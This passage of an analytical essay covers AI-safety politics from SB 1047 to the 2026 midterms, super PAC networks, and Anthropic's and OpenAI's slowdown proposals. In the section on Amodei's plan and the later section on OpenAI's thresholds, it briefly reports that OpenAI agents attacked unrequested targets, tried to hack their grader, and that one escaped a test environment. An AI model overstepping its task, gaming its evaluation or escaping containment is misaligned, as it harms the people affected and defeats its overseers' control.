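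The argument also works only if xAI is more careful than the companies it hopes to overtake. Anthropic's supporters can point to its grade in the *AI Safety Index*, which was the best of any company, while xAI's was among the three worst. Grok's record is a particular problem for the claim about values. If people will lose control of AI within a decade, they need developers who can reliably determine how a model behaves, and a few changes to Grok's instructions were enough to make it call itself Hitler. Truth-seeking isn't an obvious safeguard either, because an AI could understand the world perfectly and not care what happens to the people in it.

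xAI is now a subsidiary of a company worth $2 trillion, so it is a poor defense to say that it is young and had to catch up before it could be careful, though that argument might excuse the missing tests for Grok 4 in 2025. Musk could still hire the independent auditor that SB 1047 would have required. He would not need to wait for his rivals to agree, and the audit would not delay any model unless the auditor found something wrong.

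## What counts as an alliance: legislation and election money

In an alliance, each side gives something up for a shared aim. Musk and the safety groups have wanted the same thing at least twice, when he endorsed SB 1047 and when he tried to stop OpenAI's conversion, but that doesn't make them allies. Two sides that only want the same outcome have no reason to stay together once the matter is settled.

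Suppose two neighbours object to a new nightclub. If each of them writes to the council, they agree about the nightclub and perhaps about nothing else. But suppose they split a lawyer's bill, one of them drops a complaint about parking because the other owns a shop, and they are still working together when the next application arrives a year later. Then they are allies. Three questions separate the two cases:

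1. Does each side give something up, such as money, a demand or a useful friendship?
2. Does the cooperation last beyond the occasion that started it?
3. Is it organised, so that somebody decides who does what?

Whether a relationship counts as an alliance is often a matter of degree. Sacrifice is the best evidence of one, because people can hold joint meetings for years without either side conceding anything.

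### The supporters of SB 1047

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, meaning they help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, and only the political arm of the Center for AI Safety started out working on the risk of human extinction. Encode, then called Encode Justice, is a youth group that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager to oppose the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Economic Security California Action campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power.

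The bill had something for each sponsor. Besides the duties for developers, it would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that couldn't afford to rent from the big technology companies. This was an ordinary legislative bargain, and the sponsors were a small but organised alliance that kept working together for most of a year.

The wider list of supporters was a much looser alliance. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Newsom to sign the bill, and more than 120 Hollywood figures, among them Jane Fonda, Mark Ruffalo and J.J. Abrams, signed an open letter to him. Actors had gone on strike the year before, partly to stop studios from using digital copies of them. SB 1047 didn't address digital copies, and the union had separate bills that did, which Newsom signed in the same month. So the actors asked for a law that gave them no particular benefit, which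 suggests they were sincere. But signing a letter in the last weeks of a campaign takes little effort, and nobody had to change the bill to get their support.

Employees of the AI companies risked more. In September 2024, over 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom in a letter to sign the bill. Those still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, while those who had left had less to lose. The letter didn't create a lasting organization, but it showed that a company's official position could differ from what many of its researchers thought, which became important again in 2026.

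Few founders joined them. Simon Last, who co-founded the software company Notion, spoke up for SB 1047, while Y Combinator had organised a letter against it from more than 100 startups. The founders who supported the bill had no organisation backing them.

Anthropic's part is the hardest to classify. In July 2024 it told Wiener that it would support the bill only if he changed it, objecting above all to the proposed new agency and to enforcement before any harm had happened. Wiener gave way on both points in August. In return, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom in favour of the bill, but he admitted that Anthropic was not certain about it, and the letter was not a formal endorsement. A supporter of the original bill could reasonably complain that Wiener gave up too much of it for a hedged letter, especially since Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

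### Encode's brief and OpenAI's subpoenas

In December 2024 Encode, which was not a party to Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, asked to file a brief supporting his request to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Encode argued that the public had a stake in keeping a safety-minded nonprofit in charge of OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, publicly supported the filing.

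By the three tests, this was not an alliance. Encode supported Musk with a brief and got nothing from him in return. He didn't have to change his case, his companies or his view of any law. There is no sign that the two planned anything together. When Encode returned to California's legislature the next year, Musk said nothing about the bill it was sponsoring.

OpenAI suspected otherwise. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits, including the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group that had criticised the conversion but had not joined the case.

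Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. That is a fair question about a court brief, since a rich litigant could pay a charity to make his arguments look disinterested. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. Concern about Musk's funding also doesn't explain why OpenAI needed correspondence about a state bill he hadn't supported. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

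The episode shows that a group can be harmed by being taken for someone's ally, even when there is no alliance. Encode faced legal costs and suspicion because it seemed close to Musk, but it had none of the money or influence that a real ally of his might have had. It wasn't tied to Musk afterwards, either. In 2026 it helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, which many OpenAI employees signed.

### SB 53

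Wiener introduced a milder bill in 2025, and most of the core alliance from before the veto backed it. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as before. Its strictest requirements apply only to those that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish a report on each new model they release and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees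 who report serious dangers, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, and revives the plan for CalCompute.

It omits most of what companies had disliked in SB 1047, including the yearly audit and the duty to be able to shut a model down. A company that finds an unreasonable risk may still release the model, as long as it follows its own published framework and doesn't lie about it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, this time without hedging. The legislature passed it five days later, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Anthropic said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Congress agreed on one. It also said that it already did most of what the bill required, so the endorsement is weak evidence that it sacrificed anything. It did give up the freedom to stop doing those things, since a large developer that abandons its framework now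 breaks the law.

The endorsement also hurt Anthropic politically. In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt startups.

SB 53 is a poor example of what Sacks described because, as Amodei pointed out, it exempts startups from its heaviest duties. Those duties apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, which all already had documents similar to the ones the law requires. Sacks's complaint makes more sense as a prediction. If 50 states each pass a modest law, complying with all of them may be a real burden, and a company with a large policy staff will manage it more easily than one that has just crossed the revenue threshold.

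Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, defended Anthropic. He called it "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and said that other laboratories, which he did not name, ignored safety. Hoffman sits on the board of Microsoft and was an early donor to OpenAI, both competitors of Anthropic. Sacks replied by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and accused Anthropic of bringing in regulation through Democratic states.

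Hoffman's defence helped Anthropic for a few days, but he didn't commit to supporting any particular rule. It also supported one of Sacks's points, because a company that wants Republican votes gains little from the praise of one of the best-known Democratic donors in technology. Anthropic and the bill's sponsors had a better claim to be allies, since they had now worked on two bills in a row, although the sponsors had written both and Anthropic had got involved late each time.

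### Two networks of super PACs

Giving election money takes more commitment than giving an endorsement, because a donor can't take the money back and the losing side remembers. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing a $100 million network called Leading the Future. The network would support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it believed held the industry back. The organisers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened many candidates in 2024, and hired one of its strategists.

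The super PAC network Leading the Future raised $80.8 million, most of it from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's database of election filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and it supports a single federal AI law that would override stricter state ones.

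Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started the Public First network in response. It too has a super PAC for each party, plus one that works with both. The super PACs sit under Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred any use of the money on elections, so Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) was not quite accurate in presenting the gift as support for candidates. A second gift brought the total to $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

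The condition limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it seems to, because if the company pays for a nonprofit's polling, staff and issue campaigns, other donors' money can go to advertisements about candidates. But it does stop Anthropic from spending its own money through Public First to elect members of Congress, so the super PACs need other donors.

By the tests above, this is the clearest alliance between safety advocates and an AI company. It has a budget and full-time staff, and Anthropic donated a second time. It is less certain what each side gives up. The $40 million is less than 0.003% of the $1.5 trillion Anthropic was worth when it went public, and the White House's anger may have harmed it more. The advocates gave up some of their reputation for independence.

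Leading the Future was also an alliance, between investors and a senior figure at an AI company, and it broke up faster. An alliance with only a handful of donors is easy to organise, but it can lose a third of them in a month. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million, but told OpenAI's staff in the autumn that he no longer would. Employees had objected to the gift, and he called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, add that the investor Ron Conway regretted giving $500,000, and that the network reported no new donations between July and September.

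### What Moskovitz, Tallinn and other safety donors gave

Neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn is known to have given money to the 2026 elections. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which the network's lead super PAC filed for April to June, names eight donors. Amodei gave $1 million. Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million, including $400,000 from the safety researcher Jan Leike. The other two donors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People at Anthropic supplied about 92% of the committee's income in those months.

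That is one committee in one quarter, so the absence of the two men's names proves little. Tallinn is Estonian, and American law bars foreign citizens from giving to election campaigns unless they are permanent residents. He can pay for research and some kinds of advocacy, but a super PAC couldn't lawfully take his money.

Moskovitz has no such obstacle. In 2016 he and Tuna announced $20 million for Democratic candidates and groups, and he was active in national politics again in 2024. A private foundation is not allowed to fund election campaigns, so he would have to give the money himself. He may also have given to Public First Action, whose donors are secret. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that only $20 million of the $80 million had come from Anthropic. The sources of most of the remaining $60 million are not public.

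Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this arrangement. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, and because of Anthropic's condition, that money must have come from somebody else. Transparency is among the group's chief demands on AI companies, yet it hid who was paying for its own campaign. Leading the Future, by contrast, named nearly all the donors behind its election spending, though its affiliated nonprofit also has secret donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, answered that the structure "seems pretty standard". That is true in Washington, but it doesn't address the charge of inconsistency. Transformer's criticism deserves more weight because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no motive to embarrass safety donors.

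Smaller gifts went straight to candidates. A person may give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth over $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth over $300,000. Staff at Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research gave too. Anthropic's staff gave the most to Alex Bores, who received $186,000, and Wiener, who received more than $110,000. Bores is the main author of New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53. A campaign can spend this money however it likes, while a super PAC has to plan its advertisements without consulting the candidate.

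*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that super PACs, nonprofits and individuals advocating AI safety had spent $48 million by mid-October. Some of the donors come from the cryptocurrency industry, as do the backlash's loudest voices. Jacob Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism in New York. He told Curi that he began giving when he saw Leading the Future, because he didn't want politicians to fear speaking about AI the way they had feared speaking about cryptocurrency in 2024. Chris Larsen, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed another group on the safety side.

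Labour groups also became involved again, and were more organised than they had been for the actors' letter of 2024. The Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million from AI company employees and others, including two teachers' unions. Gage classes its supporters as populists who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Researchers worried about extinction and teachers worried about their jobs are paying into the same fund. Each side makes a modest concession by accepting campaigns that stress the other's worry.

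### New York's 12th district

The two networks opposed each other most directly in Manhattan, where Bores ran in the Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, its only opposition spending that year. Public First spent $13.2 million to support him, over half of the total that Citation Needed's *Public First* had recorded for the network by October. Including smaller groups, spending on the race totaled $27 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

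Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had no large AI donor and told both companies on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Like Bores, he had campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

So Leading the Future got rid of an opponent, but another supporter of regulation took his place. Public First outspent it by about three to two and lost. The race may still have served both groups as a warning, because any state legislator considering an AI law now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising and that somebody might spend more to defend them.

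### The November results

After the primary, the networks spent more cautiously. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, because voters had turned strongly against AI companies and data centres. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates who were going to win anyway. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill requiring a kill switch for AI.

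The table shows the most informative races. Public First's sums run only to 22 October.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
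| North Carolina 1st | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | – | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Texas 35th | – | $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | De La Cruz lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| California 11th | – | At least $3 million to a group backing Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th, Pennsylvania 7th | – | For three Democrats | All three won |
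| Nebraska, Senate | – | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sources disagree on how much each side spent. Gage uses a tracker that puts the accelerationists' spending at $27.9 million and their opponents' at $44.4 million. Citation Needed puts spending by Leading the Future alone at $37.6 million, which would make the two sides nearly equal.

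The results could be read as a verdict on AI. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost.

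But the Democrats took more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). All but one of those ten were Republicans. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, though the same network had chosen both for their views on AI, and a Democratic wave would produce that pattern without any AI money. In Florida, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear and notes that more voters named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran, even though Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and had good reason to claim a victory.

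Wiener's win is the result most directly connected to earlier alliances. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and he now takes over the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who helped defeat SB 1047. Money from Public First and Anthropic's employees helped him, and his critics will bring that up if he writes a federal AI bill. But he wrote SB 1047 before any of them had spent money on his campaign and before Anthropic was willing to support the bill.

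### One company, one party

Opponents of these alliances say safety advocates have become an arm of Anthropic. Citation Needed calls Anthropic the main funder of Public First and reports that critics suspect the company wants policies that would help its business. Lasher said two AI companies had an unusual interest in the Manhattan race, but Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes the wider spending as a sign of political divisions and competing visions of the future within Silicon Valley.

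The filings support much of the critics' charge. If one company's staff give 92% of a committee's donations, a candidate who accepts its help will know that they owe it largely to that company's staff. Defenders can answer that Anthropic's employees are giving their own money, that many joined the company because they were already worried about AI, and that the rules they want would bind their employer. OpenAI employees have also given money to defeat candidates backed by their company's president, which a simple contest between the two companies can't explain.

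These replies address concerns about motives better than concerns about dependence. Public First and Anthropic haven't yet had a serious public quarrel over a bill. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law is the kind of proposal that could start one, because it would have overridden many state laws, which Leading the Future also wants to do. Such a quarrel may come soon, since CNBC (2026) reported in July that AI companies and executives hoped their election spending would influence the AI bills that Congress was developing. If an advocate opposed Anthropic's version and still kept the company's funding, that would answer the critics much better than any filing can.

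The spending gives less support to the charge of partisanship. Up to 22 October, Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats, including $13.2 million on Bores, and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Without Bores, it spent nearly three times as much on Republicans as on Democrats. This drew complaints from the left, and one commenter on Transformer's article accused the group of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety". The best case for working with both parties came from Leading the Future, which told Curi that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats will have.

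The Guardrails Alliance takes the opposite view. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, wants Democrats to oppose the Trump administration on AI "boldly", because most Americans agree with them. Yet the group also campaigned against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat who went on to lose, and other Democrats warned that such tactics could elect Republicans who care less about regulation.

Public First is trying to stay between the parties, but it may fail whatever its intentions. Most of the Republicans it supported won't be in Congress, and those who will be have seen that its help didn't save their colleagues. Trump's allies, meanwhile, are attacking both Anthropic and effective altruism. A Republican who might agree with the safety advocates about AI now has less to gain from saying so, and the advocates may end up allied with only one party because the other rejects them.

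## AI companies that called for slower development in 2026

Anthropic and the safety groups both backed SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was also calling for a slowdown. Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed a training run and OpenAI had proposed limits on how capable AI should become. Tallinn had been asking for a slowdown since 2023, but he and the companies wanted very different degrees of it.

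### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the July incident had alarmed him. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm that was equally badly behaved could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

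1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The second step is legally awkward because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

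In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The delay was meant to stop AI systems from building their successors without human involvement.

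In 2024, Anthropic objected to SB 1047 partly because the bill would have let the state act before any harm had happened. Amodei now wants the government to be able to stop a model before anyone outside the company that developed it has used it.

Amodei also took a clearer position on state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden many of them, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei now wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He added that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), who had severely criticised the draft that autumn, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's stated position has therefore moved closer to that of its allies on the issue most likely to divide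 them. The critics may have persuaded the company, but the Democrats had also just won Congress, which made a broad override of state laws less likely to pass.

Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that people can make the technology safe. His position rules out the end to training new models that Tallinn asked for a few days later.

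### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

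The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Its forecasters put the postponed run into their computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work, and assumed that Anthropic's other research would continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later in the model, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

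In a simplified example, a six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days. Suppose the new model would make the company's researchers 6% faster (an invented figure). They keep working during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned by then. The company therefore mainly loses the 6% speedup for 42 days, or about two and a half days' work.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, including later ones that might speed up research by far more than 6%. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period. The first two columns of estimates below come from Lifland. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) provides the last column, using the AI Futures Project's model.

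| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits achieve so little because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates his waiting period would gain far less time than that.

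The estimates call for some caution because they all depend on one model, and the forecasters themselves stress how uncertain the results are. The forecasters also have a position to defend. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and it now wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. A tiny figure for Anthropic's delay helps their case, though they also said that even the 14-day wait would be of some use. An estimate in days also doesn't measure everything the delay is meant to achieve. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, that could matter a good deal even if the next model is just as powerful.

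Still, the slowdown was small. A few weeks earlier, the evaluator METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, the company would make more progress in a year than it used to, even if all its research stopped for six weeks.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

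### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

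To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

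Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but it is a doubtful basis for a safety limit. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's scores on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That kind of training can make a model much better at a task, such as breaking into a computer, without making it any better at predicting text.

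More seriously, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI did so after one of its agents had escaped from a test environment, so the pause is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause that no accident had forced.

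### Who pays for the safety work, and who does it

The companies had ties with safety advocates well before these proposals. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund to support independent researchers, especially those testing models for dangerous abilities. The fund began with a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Seven months earlier, Tallinn had signed the letter asking the same companies to pause. The fund is real cooperation, but it cost these very rich companies little, since they and the donors together put in less than a third of what SFF gave away in 2025.

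The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls "AI resilience", which includes protecting people against the risks of AI. It didn't say at the time how much would go to each or by when. Even a tenth of the money would be more than six times what Coefficient Giving is estimated to have spent on AI safety in 2025. But the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so its grantees would have even more reason than Moskovitz's to worry about offending their funder.

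Work that companies commission may bring the two sides closer than grants do, because outsiders get to see things the company would prefer to keep private. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident for OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August, and two weeks later Amodei linked to it when explaining why the whole industry should slow down. OpenAI had let investigators produce evidence that its main rival could use to argue against OpenAI's practices. If OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it would have chosen more compliant investigators.

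Amodei's embedded evaluators would make this sort of access permanent. Of these ties, they test Anthropic's sincerity the most, because they could embarrass the company at any time, not only after a publicly known disaster. So far, though, Anthropic has admitted them voluntarily and could presumably remove them.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The company said it had investigated and found they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details.

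The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems could still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests. They also feared the affair had made their colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

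Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. Both accounts could be accurate if the three broke a rule while trying to tell METR something they thought it needed to know. Whoever is right, the effect on other employees may be similar. Outside evaluators learn a lot from staff who are willing to talk, and staff will talk less if they think they could lose their jobs for it. SB 53 offers them little help because it protects reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not reports to METR. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was asking other companies to prove that their safeguards worked.

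Anthropic's conduct also raised doubts. Soon after Amodei's first essay, the company reportedly considered releasing a model sooner than planned. Companies discuss many plans they never carry out, and by 30 November Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better filter out misuse. But the report suggests that people inside the company still hadn't agreed on whether to slow down, even after the call to do so.

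### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

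A judge is unlikely to stop an entire industry on that basis. The suit matters here because the plaintiffs treat the companies' warnings as admissions of guilt rather than as common ground. If a chief executive says that AI might kill everyone and keeps building it, they see a company that knows its product is dangerous. Amodei's answer is that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, and that others would build it anyway. That may be a good reason for Anthropic to exist, but like Musk's rocket comparison, it leaves out the people who never agreed to take the risk. The suit may also make executives more guarded in public, which would be a loss for everyone who wants to know what they really think.

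### Marketing, or a way to shut out rivals

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise could have had other causes, but investors evidently didn't think the company had given up much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is some protection, although an employee can't easily prove that a delay would have happened anyway.

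Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it promoted regulation even when this led to accusations of hype or regulatory capture. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. He objects more to the idea behind its strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" and which aims to make good safety practices so successful that competitors copy them. Amodei says, for example, that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz thinks this works, but he considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the strategy justifies speeding up the race.

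Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and one phrase in Amodei's September essay gives that charge some support. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its place.

The details of the proposals fit the charge less well. A waiting period would bind the company with the best model first, while a competitor a few months behind could keep catching up using the models it already had. OpenAI's thresholds would work similarly, since the leader would reach each one first and have to stop until it could prove its safeguards. Altman and Brockman worry about this, and say shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The critics have a stronger case against the testing and auditing rules, because a company with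 thousands of employees can manage evaluators and paperwork more easily than a newcomer. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which are openly meant to hold back Chinese companies.

### Whether the earlier supporters had anything to do with it

The companies had their own reasons to change course. Amodei cited faster AI progress and the July incident, both of which were new. He also denied that he was adopting an old idea, writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Tallinn and Musk had signed the letter calling for that pause. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that he was right to keep building, but his explanation is plausible. Buterin had similarly asked in 2023 what people would do with the extra time.

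The four leaders are connected to these calls most clearly through the organisations they funded. Few groups have the skills to investigate a swarm of AI agents or to work as evaluators inside an AI company, and grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz helped such groups exist before the companies needed them. Amodei then used METR's report as part of his case for slowing down.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter, is a looser connection, because nonprofits close to the donors' grantees had helped organise it. Amodei took his phrase from the letter and linked to it. Its signatories included Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed perplexity as a shared measure in November. But Kaplan and Pachocki had little need to learn from a nonprofit how fast AI was improving.

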